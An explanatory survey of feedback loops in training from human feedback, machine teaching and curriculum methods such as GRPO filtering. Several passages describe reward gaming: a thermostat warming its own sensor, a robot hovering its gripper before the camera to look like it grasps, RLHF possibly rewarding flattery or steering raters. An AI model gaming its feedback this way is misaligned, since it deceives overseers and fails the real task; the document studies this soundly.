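# Feedback loops in training from human feedback and trainer-selected examples

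## How a learner can affect its own training

Machine-learning methods that train from human feedback use people's judgements of a system's behaviour to change that behaviour. For example, a person compares two attempts by a simulated robot, or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. A program then adjusts the system to produce more of what people picked. Developers use these methods for tasks that are easy to judge but hard to write down as a rule.

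The *learner* is the system whose behaviour the training changes. The *trainer* supplies its examples, tasks or feedback, and may be a teacher, a paid rater, a user, or a program acting for any of them. The *task objective* is what the trainer wants the learner to do, and the *learning objective* is the quantity that the training procedure increases. For a spam filter, the task objective is an inbox free of junk, and the learning objective is agreement with the labels people have given to a set of messages. The same behaviour usually serves both objectives.

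Trainers who can watch the learner usually change how they teach or rate it. For example, a teacher sets harder sums once the easy ones go well, and a rater gets used to a style. In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues describe how the learner's behaviour affects the teacher's response, which becomes training data and shapes the learner's later behaviour. A *feedback loop* is a path like this one, from the learner's behaviour to its later examples, tasks or feedback. Many feedback loops help, but in some the learner gets better at earning good feedback without improving at the task.

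### Learning from examples and learning from reward

In supervised learning the trainer hands over examples with the right answers attached, such as e-mails marked as junk or not junk. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the learner is on one example, and training looks for the settings θ (the learner's adjustable numbers) with the smallest expected loss:

θ* = arg min E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], where each example Z comes from a fixed distribution D

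The standard formulation of supervised learning, which *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes and then challenges, assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same source and none depends on the others or on the learner. A trainer can therefore measure errors on a few hundred examples and trust the result on the next million. If a filter misjudges 10% of all mail, its error rate on 400 independent messages will be between 7% and 13% about 95% of the time.

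Reinforcement learning has no answer key. The learner observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing is the *policy*, written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching at random and gradually settles on whatever pays. It learns to increase the *return*, which adds up the rewards of a whole run and counts later ones for less:

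G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate reward. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the learner is *myopic*. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[G].

A reinforcement learner is supposed to change what it later observes, as a thermostat changes the temperature it measures. A problem arises when the learner can also get the reward without doing the task. If a thermostat's heater also blows on the thermometer, warming the thermometer earns as much reward as warming the room, and the return G does not distinguish the two. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes the intended reward, which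 tracks the task, from the observed reward, which is the number the learner receives.

### When the examples depend on the learner

An adaptive trainer breaks the i.i.d. assumption because its choice of examples depends on the learner's earlier results. If a teacher sets only the problems that a pupil failed last week, the problems no longer come from a fixed pool. A mark of 40% on them is a poor measure of the pupil's general mathematical ability, though they may still be the right problems to set.

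A learner's influence on its own training data can sometimes help correct its errors. A program that learns to drive by copying a human sees only the positions that a competent driver gets into. One small error takes it somewhere the examples don't cover, where it makes a larger error, and the errors compound until it leaves the road. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a remedy called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert supplies the choices they would make in the states it reached, and the learner is retrained with these examples added to its data. Because the learner's mistakes determine which states the expert sees, the new examples cover situations missing from the original data.

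The data can also shift with no teacher involved. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default, charges a high interest rate because of that prediction, and so makes default more likely. They replace the fixed distribution D with D(θ), the distribution of the data that appear once a model with settings θ is in use. The usual response is to retrain whenever the data have shifted, so *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, treats the problem as a two-step cycle of fitting the model and then deploying it, which shifts the data.

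A biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, with illustrative numbers here, shows what happens when a forecaster is retrained on outcomes that its forecasts affect. The forecaster announces a chance of heads of 0.5 + θ, and the coin's true chance is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1θ, so a higher forecast makes heads more likely. (A second kind of coin leans towards tails in the same way.) If forecasts had no effect on the coin, the best θ would be 0.2. But using that forecast raises the true chance to 0.72, so retraining moves θ to 0.22, then to 0.222. It settles at 0.2/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.2222, where the forecast and the true chance are both about 72.2%.

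However, if the score counts the forecast's own influence on the coin, the loss is lowest at θ = 0.2/(1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.25. The forecaster then announces 75% for a coin whose true chance is 72.5%. This forecast is less accurate, but its expected squared error still falls from 0.2006 to 0.2000 because lopsided coins are easier to predict. Repeated retraining never finds this tiny gain, since each refit takes the latest data as given, but a procedure that scores forecasters on the data they bring about will find it.

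Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data do not shift too sharply when the model changes, and that it can fail to converge if any of these assumptions is dropped. A model that looks accurate on its own data may still be inaccurate for the wider population. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyze the worst case, in which an app's existing users come to behave as the app predicts while the wider population does the opposite. They find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

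A learner's influence on its own training data is not bad in itself. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) contrasts a collision alarm with a news feed. The alarm makes its own predictions false by getting drivers to brake, as it is meant to do. The news feed improves its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, which is not part of its task.

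### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a policy on scores derived from people's judgements. An early demonstration, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), used about 900 choices between pairs of short video clips to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. The choices took less than an hour of one person's time, while the policy practised for about 70 simulated hours. For language models, the procedure usually starts with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, and then runs as follows.

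1. The trainer samples two or more outputs from the model for the same prompt.
2. People compare the outputs and mark which they prefer.
3. The trainer fits a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how a person would score an output.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score, minus a charge for moving too far from the starting model.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a large language model. Lambert places it beside newer methods that reward answers a program can check, such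 as solutions to mathematics problems.

Since people disagree, the reward model has to predict a probability. The usual choice is the *Bradley-Terry formula*, which turns the scores r of two outputs A and B into the chance that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. From the difference of 1, the formula gives a 73.1% chance that a rater picks A. Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the raters' choices as likely as possible, so the loss on one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31, and the update pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes the scores towards each other about 2.7 times as hard (0.731 against 0.269).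 The calculation uses only the choice, so the update is the same whether the rater picked B because it was correct or because it was flattering.

The charge in the fourth step is the *KL penalty*. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write the full reward for output y to prompt x as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where π₀ is the reference model, normally the one from which training started. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved; it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient β sets the price of distance. The standard runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of two training algorithms, used β = 0.05.

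Suppose training has made answer A 100 times likelier than it was. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, and the penalty is 0.05 times that, or 0.23, so A keeps a net score of 0.97, still far above B. The penalty would cancel A's one-point lead over B only if A had become about 485 million times likelier. Small changes can add up to that in a text model, because it builds answers out of tokens (pieces of words) whose probabilities multiply. In a 200-token answer, a rise of about 10% in each token's probability is enough.

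Stiennon and colleagues use a penalty for departing from the starting model to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model has seen. This guards against overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. The penalty does not depend on whether the raters were right. If the starting model already flatters people a little, somewhat more flattery incurs only a small penalty.

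Lambert explains that in the standard setup, prompts come from a dataset and an answer has no effect on which prompt comes next. Each answer is a complete episode, so although implementations set the discount factor γ to 1, the learner is myopic from one prompt to the next. A feedback loop appears when the trainer repeats the process using the trained policy. Ouyang and colleagues note that a trainer can collect fresh comparisons on the current best policy, fit a new reward model and train a new policy, although most of their own comparisons came from earlier models trained by imitation. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat alternating between collecting feedback and training the policy as the general form of RLHF. They also report a worry, which they describe as contested, that this alternation may reward a learner for steering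 its human teacher towards feedback that is easier to satisfy.

### When a loop counts as exploited

A feedback loop is an *exploited loop* when three conditions hold together:

1. The learner's output changes later data or feedback.
2. Some such change raises the learner's score without serving the task objective.
3. Training gives the learner credit for that change, so that the behaviour behind it becomes more common.

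The first two conditions come from Everitt and colleagues, who say that a learner has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. They use causal diagrams to rule out such goals. The third condition comes from Krueger and colleagues, who distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that training reveals to the learner. They add that a learner may miss even a revealed incentive because of limited capacity, too little data or chance. Finding an opportunity for exploitation therefore does not prove that a learner has used it.

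Dog training can involve both kinds of loop. Suppose an owner is teaching a dog to stay. The dog gets up after five seconds, so the owner asks for three seconds, then four, then six. The dog's behaviour has changed its next task, which meets the first condition. But this loop corrects errors and doesn't meet the second condition, because the dog gets treats only by staying put, which is what the owner wants.

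When a dog barks at dinner and its owner passes it a scrap to keep it quiet, the barking has changed what the owner hands out. The scrap rewards the dog but does nothing for the owner's aim of a peaceful meal. Because the scrap arrives within seconds, it reinforces the barking, and the dog barks more the next night. If the owner had instead held out and then, feeling guilty, served a larger breakfast, barking would still have earned the dog extra food without serving the owner's aim, but the dog would hardly connect breakfast with barking. A cleverer dog might jump up at guests so that somebody tells it to sit and rewards it for sitting. This is a positive circuit, a repeatable sequence of actions that ends where it began, with a net gain in reward.

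In OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators judged from the video, so they approved this behaviour and the training procedure reinforced it. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The robot could still affect its ratings through its behaviour, but hovering in front of the camera no longer got the evaluators' approval.

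The third condition is the easiest to create by accident. A trainer may reward each learner only for immediate feedback, but run several learners side by side, keep the ones with the best scores at the end of the month and copy them. Krueger and colleagues point out that this outer round of selection also depends on how a learner's behaviour slowly changes its own data. It can favour a learner that has made its users easier to please, even though no single update rewarded it for doing so.

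## Choosing examples that make the task smaller

A trainer who knows the answer can show the learner only the examples needed to identify it and leave out most of what a random sample would contain. How many examples this saves depends on how the learner interprets the ones it sees. A learner that misinterprets them can reach a worse answer than it would have from random examples.

### How much work selection saves

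*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares random examples with examples the learner asks for and examples a teacher picks. In the task used for this comparison, the learner has to find a cut-off on a line from 0 to 1. Points below the cut-off are negative, points at or above it are positive, and every label is correct.

Random examples show only that the cut-off lies between the highest negative point and the lowest positive point so far. After n examples, the points lie about 1/n apart on average, which is why Zhu and colleagues put the number needed for an error of 0.001 "on the order of 1000". But the gap around the cut-off is usually wider than average, because a wide gap is more likely than a narrow one to contain any given point. This gap averages about 2/n, so narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 examples. A 95% chance of a gap that small requires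 about 4,700.

A learner that picks its own queries can query the midpoint of the remaining interval each time and discard the half that cannot contain the cut-off. Ten queries are enough, because they shrink the interval 1,024-fold. A teacher who knows the cut-off is at 0.7 needs only two examples, a negative one at 0.6995 and a positive one at 0.7005.

| Width of the remaining gap | Random examples (average) | Learner's own queries | Teacher's examples |
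|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | about 200 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.001 | about 2,000 | 10 | 2 |

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes learning from queries as exponentially faster than learning from random examples. This is a reason to choose carefully which of a model's outputs people rate.

Zhu and colleagues argue that training a learner can be useful even when the teacher already knows the answer, because people often cannot hand over what they know directly. A geologist can tell igneous rock from sedimentary rock but cannot copy that ability into a student's head, so she picks samples to show the student. An attacker who sends e-mails designed to shift a spam filter's threshold is solving the same problem.

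The *teaching dimension* measures how few examples a helpful teacher can get away with. It goes back to Goldman and Kearns (1995), and Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, restate it. A *concept* is one possible answer, a rule that labels every item positive or negative, and a *concept class* is the collection of answers that the learner considers possible. A *teaching set* for a concept is a set of correctly labelled examples that rules out every other concept in the class. Then

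TD(concept) = the size of its smallest teaching set

TD(class) = the largest TD of any concept in the class

If the cut-off can lie in any of 1,000 slots along the line, one example on each side of the right slot rules out all the others, so the teaching dimension is 2.

Other classes are much harder to teach. Kirkpatrick and colleagues consider a class in which at most one item is positive. For example, at most one of 100 machine parts might be faulty. If part 37 is faulty, the teacher only has to show that part. If none is faulty, the teacher has to show all 100, since any part left out might be the faulty one, so the teaching dimension is 100.

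A learner that sees random parts would soon conclude that hardly any are faulty, which is a good approximate answer. The *VC dimension*, a standard measure of how many random examples a class requires, is the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. It is only 1 here because no two parts can both be faulty. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) mentions an infinite class with a VC dimension of 1 in which no concept has a finite teaching set. A teaching set has to meet a stricter standard, though, because it must identify the exact answer, while random examples only have to get the learner close.

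The teacher also has to know how the learner turns examples into answers. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that fits a line through the origin, y = θx. If it uses ordinary least squares, one point on the line is enough to teach it θ. But many learners shrink their estimates towards zero to avoid overfitting, which gives θ = xy/(x² + λ), where λ sets the amount of shrinkage. With λ = 1 and a true slope of 2, the correct example (1, 2) produces a slope of 1. To get a slope of 2, the teacher has to show a false example such as (1, 4).

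### When it pays to watch the learner

In all these cases the teacher could have written the list of examples in advance. In *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) asked when a teacher does better by looking at the learner's current guess before choosing the next example. Their learner keeps a *version space*, the set of hypotheses that fit the examples so far. After each example it picks the hypothesis it ranks highest among those left.

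They prove that adapting saves nothing if the ranking does not depend on the learner's current guess. This covers a learner that picks at random from the version space and one that always ranks simpler hypotheses higher. The teacher has to rule out every rival that ranks at least as high as the target, and the examples that do this are the same whatever the learner is guessing.

Adapting to the learner can help the teacher only if the learner's ranking of possible guesses is local, meaning that it depends on the current guess. A learner that makes the smallest change that fits the new example has a local ranking. The ranking must also contain ties, because otherwise the teacher could work out the learner's moves beforehand.

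Chen and colleagues show the gain from adaptive teaching on a grid where the learner has to find one or two hidden rectangles from labelled cells. The learner prefers small edits and is slow to change the number of rectangles. The hardest case is a learner that starts with two rectangles when the target is one. An adaptive teacher first removes the extra rectangle and then moves the other's edges. If the starting rectangles contain k cells, the best fixed list of examples is longer than the best adaptive sequence by a factor that grows at least in proportion to k/log k. In simulations the adaptive teacher did best from every starting point, but its lead was large only in this case.

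They then tested people recruited online. In one study, 215 participants drew rectangles and redrew them to fit new cells. Those who had needed two rectangles kept two in 89% of the trials where one would now have been enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the interface may have encouraged small edits by letting people drag existing edges. In a second study, 200 participants acted as learners, and adaptive teaching needed significantly fewer examples than either random examples or a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy ignored where the learner had started, so some of the gain may have come from knowing how people revise their guesses rather than from watching them do it.

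Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied a learner that uses gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. After each example it adjusts its weights w by a small step against the gradient of the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The teacher knows the best weights w* and picks the example that brings w closest to them. One step changes the squared distance to w* by

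η²T₁ − 2ηT₂

where T₁ is the squared size of the gradient, which Liu and colleagues call the example's difficulty, and T₂ is its usefulness, which measures how far the step leads towards w*.

A learner with one weight shows the trade-off. Suppose it fits y = wx with the loss ½(wx − y)², the true weight is 1, w starts at 0, and the learning rate η is 0.1. Each step on an example at x multiplies the error in w by 1 − 0.1x². At x = 1 the error shrinks by 10% a step and takes 66 steps to reach 0.001. At x = 3 it shrinks by 90% a step and takes three steps to reach 0.001. At x = 5 the learner overshoots, and the error grows by 50% a step.

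Liu and colleagues prove that their teacher is never slower than random examples if a learner closer to w* always needs less further teaching. Squared error meets this condition when the teacher can use any example up to a fixed size. They also prove an exponential speed-up, where the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The teacher must be free to construct examples, and the loss must be well behaved, as squared error and logistic loss are. A teacher limited to a fixed pool gets the same speed-up only if it can rescale the examples and the pool covers enough directions.

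In experiments on handwritten digits, the taught learners converged much faster than those given random examples. The teacher tended to pick easy digits first and harder ones later. On colour photographs, Liu and colleagues taught only the last layer of an already trained network, so their results are weak evidence about teaching a whole network from scratch.

Chen and colleagues point out that this learner is completely predictable. A teacher who knew its starting weights could list every example in advance, so the teacher's advantage over random examples comes from selection, not adapting. Watching the learner becomes useful when the teacher cannot compute its state. Liu and colleagues also built teachers that query the learner's outputs because they cannot see its weights. These teachers still beat random examples in most tests.

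### How people choose examples

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, reports that Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) found three distinct strategies in how untrained people teach. One was to start with easy cases and work up to harder ones. In the cut-off task, this means starting far from the boundary, whereas the smallest teaching set is right at the boundary. Khan and colleagues explain the strategy as an attempt to keep the learner's expected error low after every example, but the teaching dimension counts only the examples needed to finish. The survey found very little other work on how people design such sequences, so it is hard to tell how general the pattern is.

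People may also get better at choosing examples as they teach. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) examines untrained users who see the learner's response after each example and can work out from it which examples help. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the learner could describe a good lesson to its teacher. For instance, to teach a cut-off of 0.3, the teacher should show a negative example at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31.

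### Mistaking chosen examples for random ones

Examples that teach a learner one thing well can mislead it about another. Suppose cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those above a cut-off of 0.99 are positive, so 1 case in 100 is positive. If the teacher shows 0.9895 as negative and 0.9905 as positive, the learner can locate the cut-off almost exactly. But if the learner also estimates how common positive cases are, and treats the two examples as random draws, it will conclude that half of all cases are positive.

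Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, notes that Bayesian learners, which update probabilities as evidence comes in, typically assume their examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), even when a teacher has designed them. More examples of the same kind make the learner more confident without correcting its estimate. After 50 positive and 50 negative examples, it still estimates that 50% of cases are positive, with a margin of error of only about 10 percentage points.

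The mistake matters most in ambiguous cases. Suppose a warning sign appears in 90% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones. If 100 of 10,000 cases are positive, the sign appears in 90 positives and 990 negatives, so a case with the sign has an 8.3% chance of being positive. A learner that assumes half of all cases are positive will estimate that chance at 90%. The trainer can prevent this by supplying the true rate of positives, or by giving each negative example 99 times the weight of a positive one.

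### Reading the teacher's intent

A learner that knows someone is teaching it can use that fact as evidence. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) modelled human teaching in this way, with a teacher and a learner who each reason about the other. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, write this kind of reasoning as a pair of rules for examples d and answers h, all equally likely at the start:

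P(teacher shows d, given h) ∝ P(learner infers h, given d)

P(learner infers h, given d) ∝ P(teacher shows d, given h)

The teacher favours examples that lead the learner to the right answer, and the learner infers that answer by considering which examples such a teacher would have shown for each possible answer.

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a *literal* person, who is only trying to reach the goal, takes the grass or the pavement equally often. A *pedagogic* person, who is trying to teach the robot, always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of one half that grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. If the robot assumes the person is literal, its estimate falls to one third. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, its estimate falls to zero,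 which is unjustified if the person was only walking to the goal.

Milli and Dragan prove that reading a teaching intent into a literal person is never better, and can be worse, than taking a teacher literally. The proof covers any task in which person and robot share the same payoff U. With the person written first, the robot second, and P and L for pedagogic and literal,

U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P)

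The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

They tested this on demonstrations that an earlier study had collected from 60 people. Participants crossed a grid to a goal, over tiles in three colours, and each colour could be safe or carry a penalty. Some participants were scored only on their own path. Others knew that a learner would see their path and that the learner's score would add to their bonus. The robot had to infer which colours were safe. As the proof implies, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were.

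The literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one even when people were trying to teach, but the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach and that this variation hurts the pedagogic robot more, and they found some evidence for this. Letting the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was did not improve its performance.

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, had more success with a learner that reasons about its teacher. They started from Liu and colleagues' set-up and had the teacher pick one example from a random batch of 20. Their learner takes the ordinary gradient step and then adds a second one:

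extra step = −2βη² (g − ḡ)

Here g is the gradient for the chosen example, and ḡ is the average gradient over the batch, weighted by how likely a helpful teacher would have been to choose each example. The learner therefore also uses the examples the teacher didn't choose as evidence. The number β sets how strongly the learner assumes the teacher is helpful, and at β = 0 it learns in the ordinary way. Yuan and colleagues prove that the extra step does no harm if β is large enough and, roughly, the chosen example moves the learner towards the target more than the runner-up would.

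The teacher-aware learner was much faster than the ordinary one at regression, image classification and inferring rewards from demonstrations. It kept an advantage even when it saw only one of the examples the teacher had passed over. It also did significantly better with human teachers, who chose the most helpful of ten arrows on a small map. With a teacher who chose examples at random, the benefit disappeared, which Yuan and colleagues attributed to over-interpretation. Against a teacher who always picked the least helpful example, a learner that knew this could set β below zero and still learn, while an ordinary learner barely improved.

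Yuan and colleagues' result probably differs from Milli and Dragan's because their learner knew exactly which ten arrows the person had to choose from, while Milli and Dragan's robot had to model all the paths a person might have walked. Everyone in the arrow study was also trying to teach. When the trainer's intent is uncertain, Milli and Dragan's proof supports reading the examples literally.

### Collusion between teacher and learner

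If the learner relies entirely on the teacher's choice of examples, their content doesn't matter. Suppose the teacher and learner share a numbered list of possible answers. The teacher shows item 12, and the learner ignores its label and looks up answer 12. As Zhu and colleagues note, any class with such a list would have a teaching dimension of 1, however complicated its concepts. Theorists call this *collusion*, or a coding trick.

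Goldman and Mathias (1996) proposed the most widely accepted test for it. In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' statement, T(C) is the set of correctly labelled examples that the teacher shows for concept C, and L(S) is the learner's answer to a set of examples S. The pair is successful if L(T(C)) = C for every concept. It is also collusion-free if

L(S) = C for every set S that contains T(C) and is consistent with C

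In other words, once the learner has reached the right answer, more true examples never change its mind.

A secret code for cut-offs fails this test. Suppose item 12 stands for a cut-off at 300 and item 13 for a cut-off at 700. Both items lie below both cut-offs, so both are negative in either case. A learner shown both items has seen the example for 300 and nothing that contradicts 300, so it must answer 300. By the same reasoning it must answer 700, but it can't give both answers.

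Two concepts clash when the examples for each also fit the other. Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that a teaching scheme has a successful, collusion-free learner exactly when no two concepts clash. The *no-clash teaching dimension* is the number of examples that the best scheme without clashes needs in the worst case, so no collusion-free scheme can do better.

The test still allows useful conventions. One example is now enough to teach a cut-off, because the teacher shows the lowest positive item and the learner puts the cut-off at the lowest positive item it has seen. With random examples, this learner would tend to guess too high. For the 100 machine parts, the learner can assume that no part is faulty until it sees one that is, so teaching "none is faulty" takes no examples instead of 100.

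The no-clash condition also allows conventions that look more like codes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe four items in a ring, where each concept is a pair of neighbours. The example "item 1 is positive" fits both the pair (1, 2) and the pair (4, 1), but teacher and learner can agree that the item shown always comes first in its pair. No concepts clash, so the condition allows this scheme, which needs only one example per concept, while the ordinary teaching dimension is 2. Kirkpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that collusion has no general definition.

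*Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) lists several other conditions that theorists have proposed. Zilles and colleagues (2011) require a scheme to work for any ordering of the concepts or examples, which makes a numbered list useless. Angluin and Kriķis (1997) give the teacher and the learner incompatible sets of hypotheses, so they have no common list to refer to.

Theorists still don't know whether the no-clash teaching dimension can ever exceed the VC dimension. If it can't, a teacher who avoids collusion never needs more examples than the VC dimension, which is also used to bound how many random examples a learner needs. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) confirms this for one family of classes, in which each concept consists of a point and its immediate neighbours in a network that can be drawn flat without crossing lines. Two examples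 are always enough, down from an earlier bound of five, but deciding whether one is enough is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

Goldman and Mathias's condition applies to a fixed set of examples, but an adaptive teacher could also hide a code in the order of its examples. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020) describes collusion in step-by-step teaching as "not well understood" and proposes a broader condition, which is the same as Goldman and Mathias's when the teacher shows all the examples at once.

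## Adjusting the difficulty of tasks to the learner's progress

A trainer who cannot see inside a learner can still count how often it succeeds, and can use that count to set the next task. The procedure has three steps, which the trainer repeats:

1. Measure the learner's success rate on each kind of task.
2. Choose tasks at the edge of its ability, which it solves sometimes but not always.
3. Train on them for a while, then measure again, because the edge has moved.

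The teaching dimension is the number of examples needed to identify an answer. A learner trained by reward, however, must produce a good answer before training can reinforce one. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it wastes nearly all its practice. On an easier version of the task it might succeed one time in five, and what it learns there may help it succeed at the harder version.

### From hand-made lessons to automatic ones

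*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) gave its name to training on examples in an order that gradually introduces more concepts, and more complex ones. The paper suggested that a good order could both speed up training and improve the final result. In early work, a person designed the order by hand.

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, automated the choice. Each time the learner returns to a task, a teacher program records the change r in its score since last time. It keeps a running average Q of those changes for each task:

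new Q = αr + (1 − α) × old Q

where α sets how quickly old results fade. The teacher mostly picks the task with the largest Q, ignoring the sign. A large positive Q marks a task that the learner is getting better at, and a large negative Q marks one that it is forgetting.

One test used mazes in Minecraft, the hardest of which had four rooms separated by lava and walls. A learner that trained only on the hardest mazes made no progress, and one that trained on an even mix of mazes improved slowly. The automatic curriculum did about as well as one tuned by hand. In a second test, on adding long numbers, the automatic curriculum beat the best hand-made one when a single setting controlled the length of both numbers. When the two lengths varied separately, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat and an even mix was competitive. Each result is an average of only three runs.

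*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes two ways that choosing tasks by progress can also waste practice. The teacher keeps returning to a task the learner has almost mastered, because the score on that task still changes slightly while the score on a harder task the learner has not begun to solve stays the same. At the start, when every score is zero, the teacher cannot tell which tasks the learner is ready to learn.

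### Why medium difficulty teaches most

Developers now use the same idea to train language models on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics with a known answer. The grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the training procedure scores each attempt against the others:

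advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it gets +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no training signal.

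If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that its G attempts all succeed or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls the silent-group rate. A trainer could instead keep sampling the same problem until it has at least one success and one failure, which takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average (*Single-stream Policy Optimization*, 2025).

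| Success rate | Chance that 8 attempts all agree | Average attempts until results differ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 3 |
| 80% or 20% | 17% | 5.25 |
| 95% or 5% | 66% | 20 |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 100 |

Among groups that give a signal, the signal is stronger when the share of correct answers is closer to half. *Actor-Curator* (2026) shows that the average absolute value of the advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is now the share of correct answers in the group. It peaks at 1 when half the answers are correct and falls to 0.66 when one in eight is. This average measures how strongly a problem pushes on the model, but not whether the model learns anything useful for other problems.

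### Gains and failures

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known filter based on this principle, *dynamic sampling*. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem. The trainer discards every problem on which all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, and draws new problems until the batch is full. The filter discards more problems as training goes on, because the share that the model solves every time keeps rising.

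Yu and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Four changes raised that to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. Dynamic sampling required more attempts per step but fewer steps, so total training time hardly changed. The eight-point gain came on top of the other four changes, so dynamic sampling might have added more or less on its own.

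*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports less success with dynamic sampling. With eight attempts per problem, accuracy peaked at around step 75, and after that the model did worse with dynamic sampling than without it. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove the correct answers from a group and leave only inferior ones to compare. Yu and colleagues' filter discards whole groups, so either this explanation is wrong or the procedure was different.

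A filter can also unintentionally change the mix of tasks a model is trained on. The developers of a reasoning model for Indian languages wanted 70% of its training tasks to come from a set scored by a judge model and 30% from mathematics and multiple-choice questions marked right or wrong. According to *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the filter kept every group from the judged set but discarded 35–49% of the mathematics and multiple-choice groups, so the actual split was about 80:20. Replacing the discarded groups made each step 2.27 times slower than in a run with only judged tasks, and the developers stopped after thirty steps. They had missed the problem because they monitored only the judged tasks.

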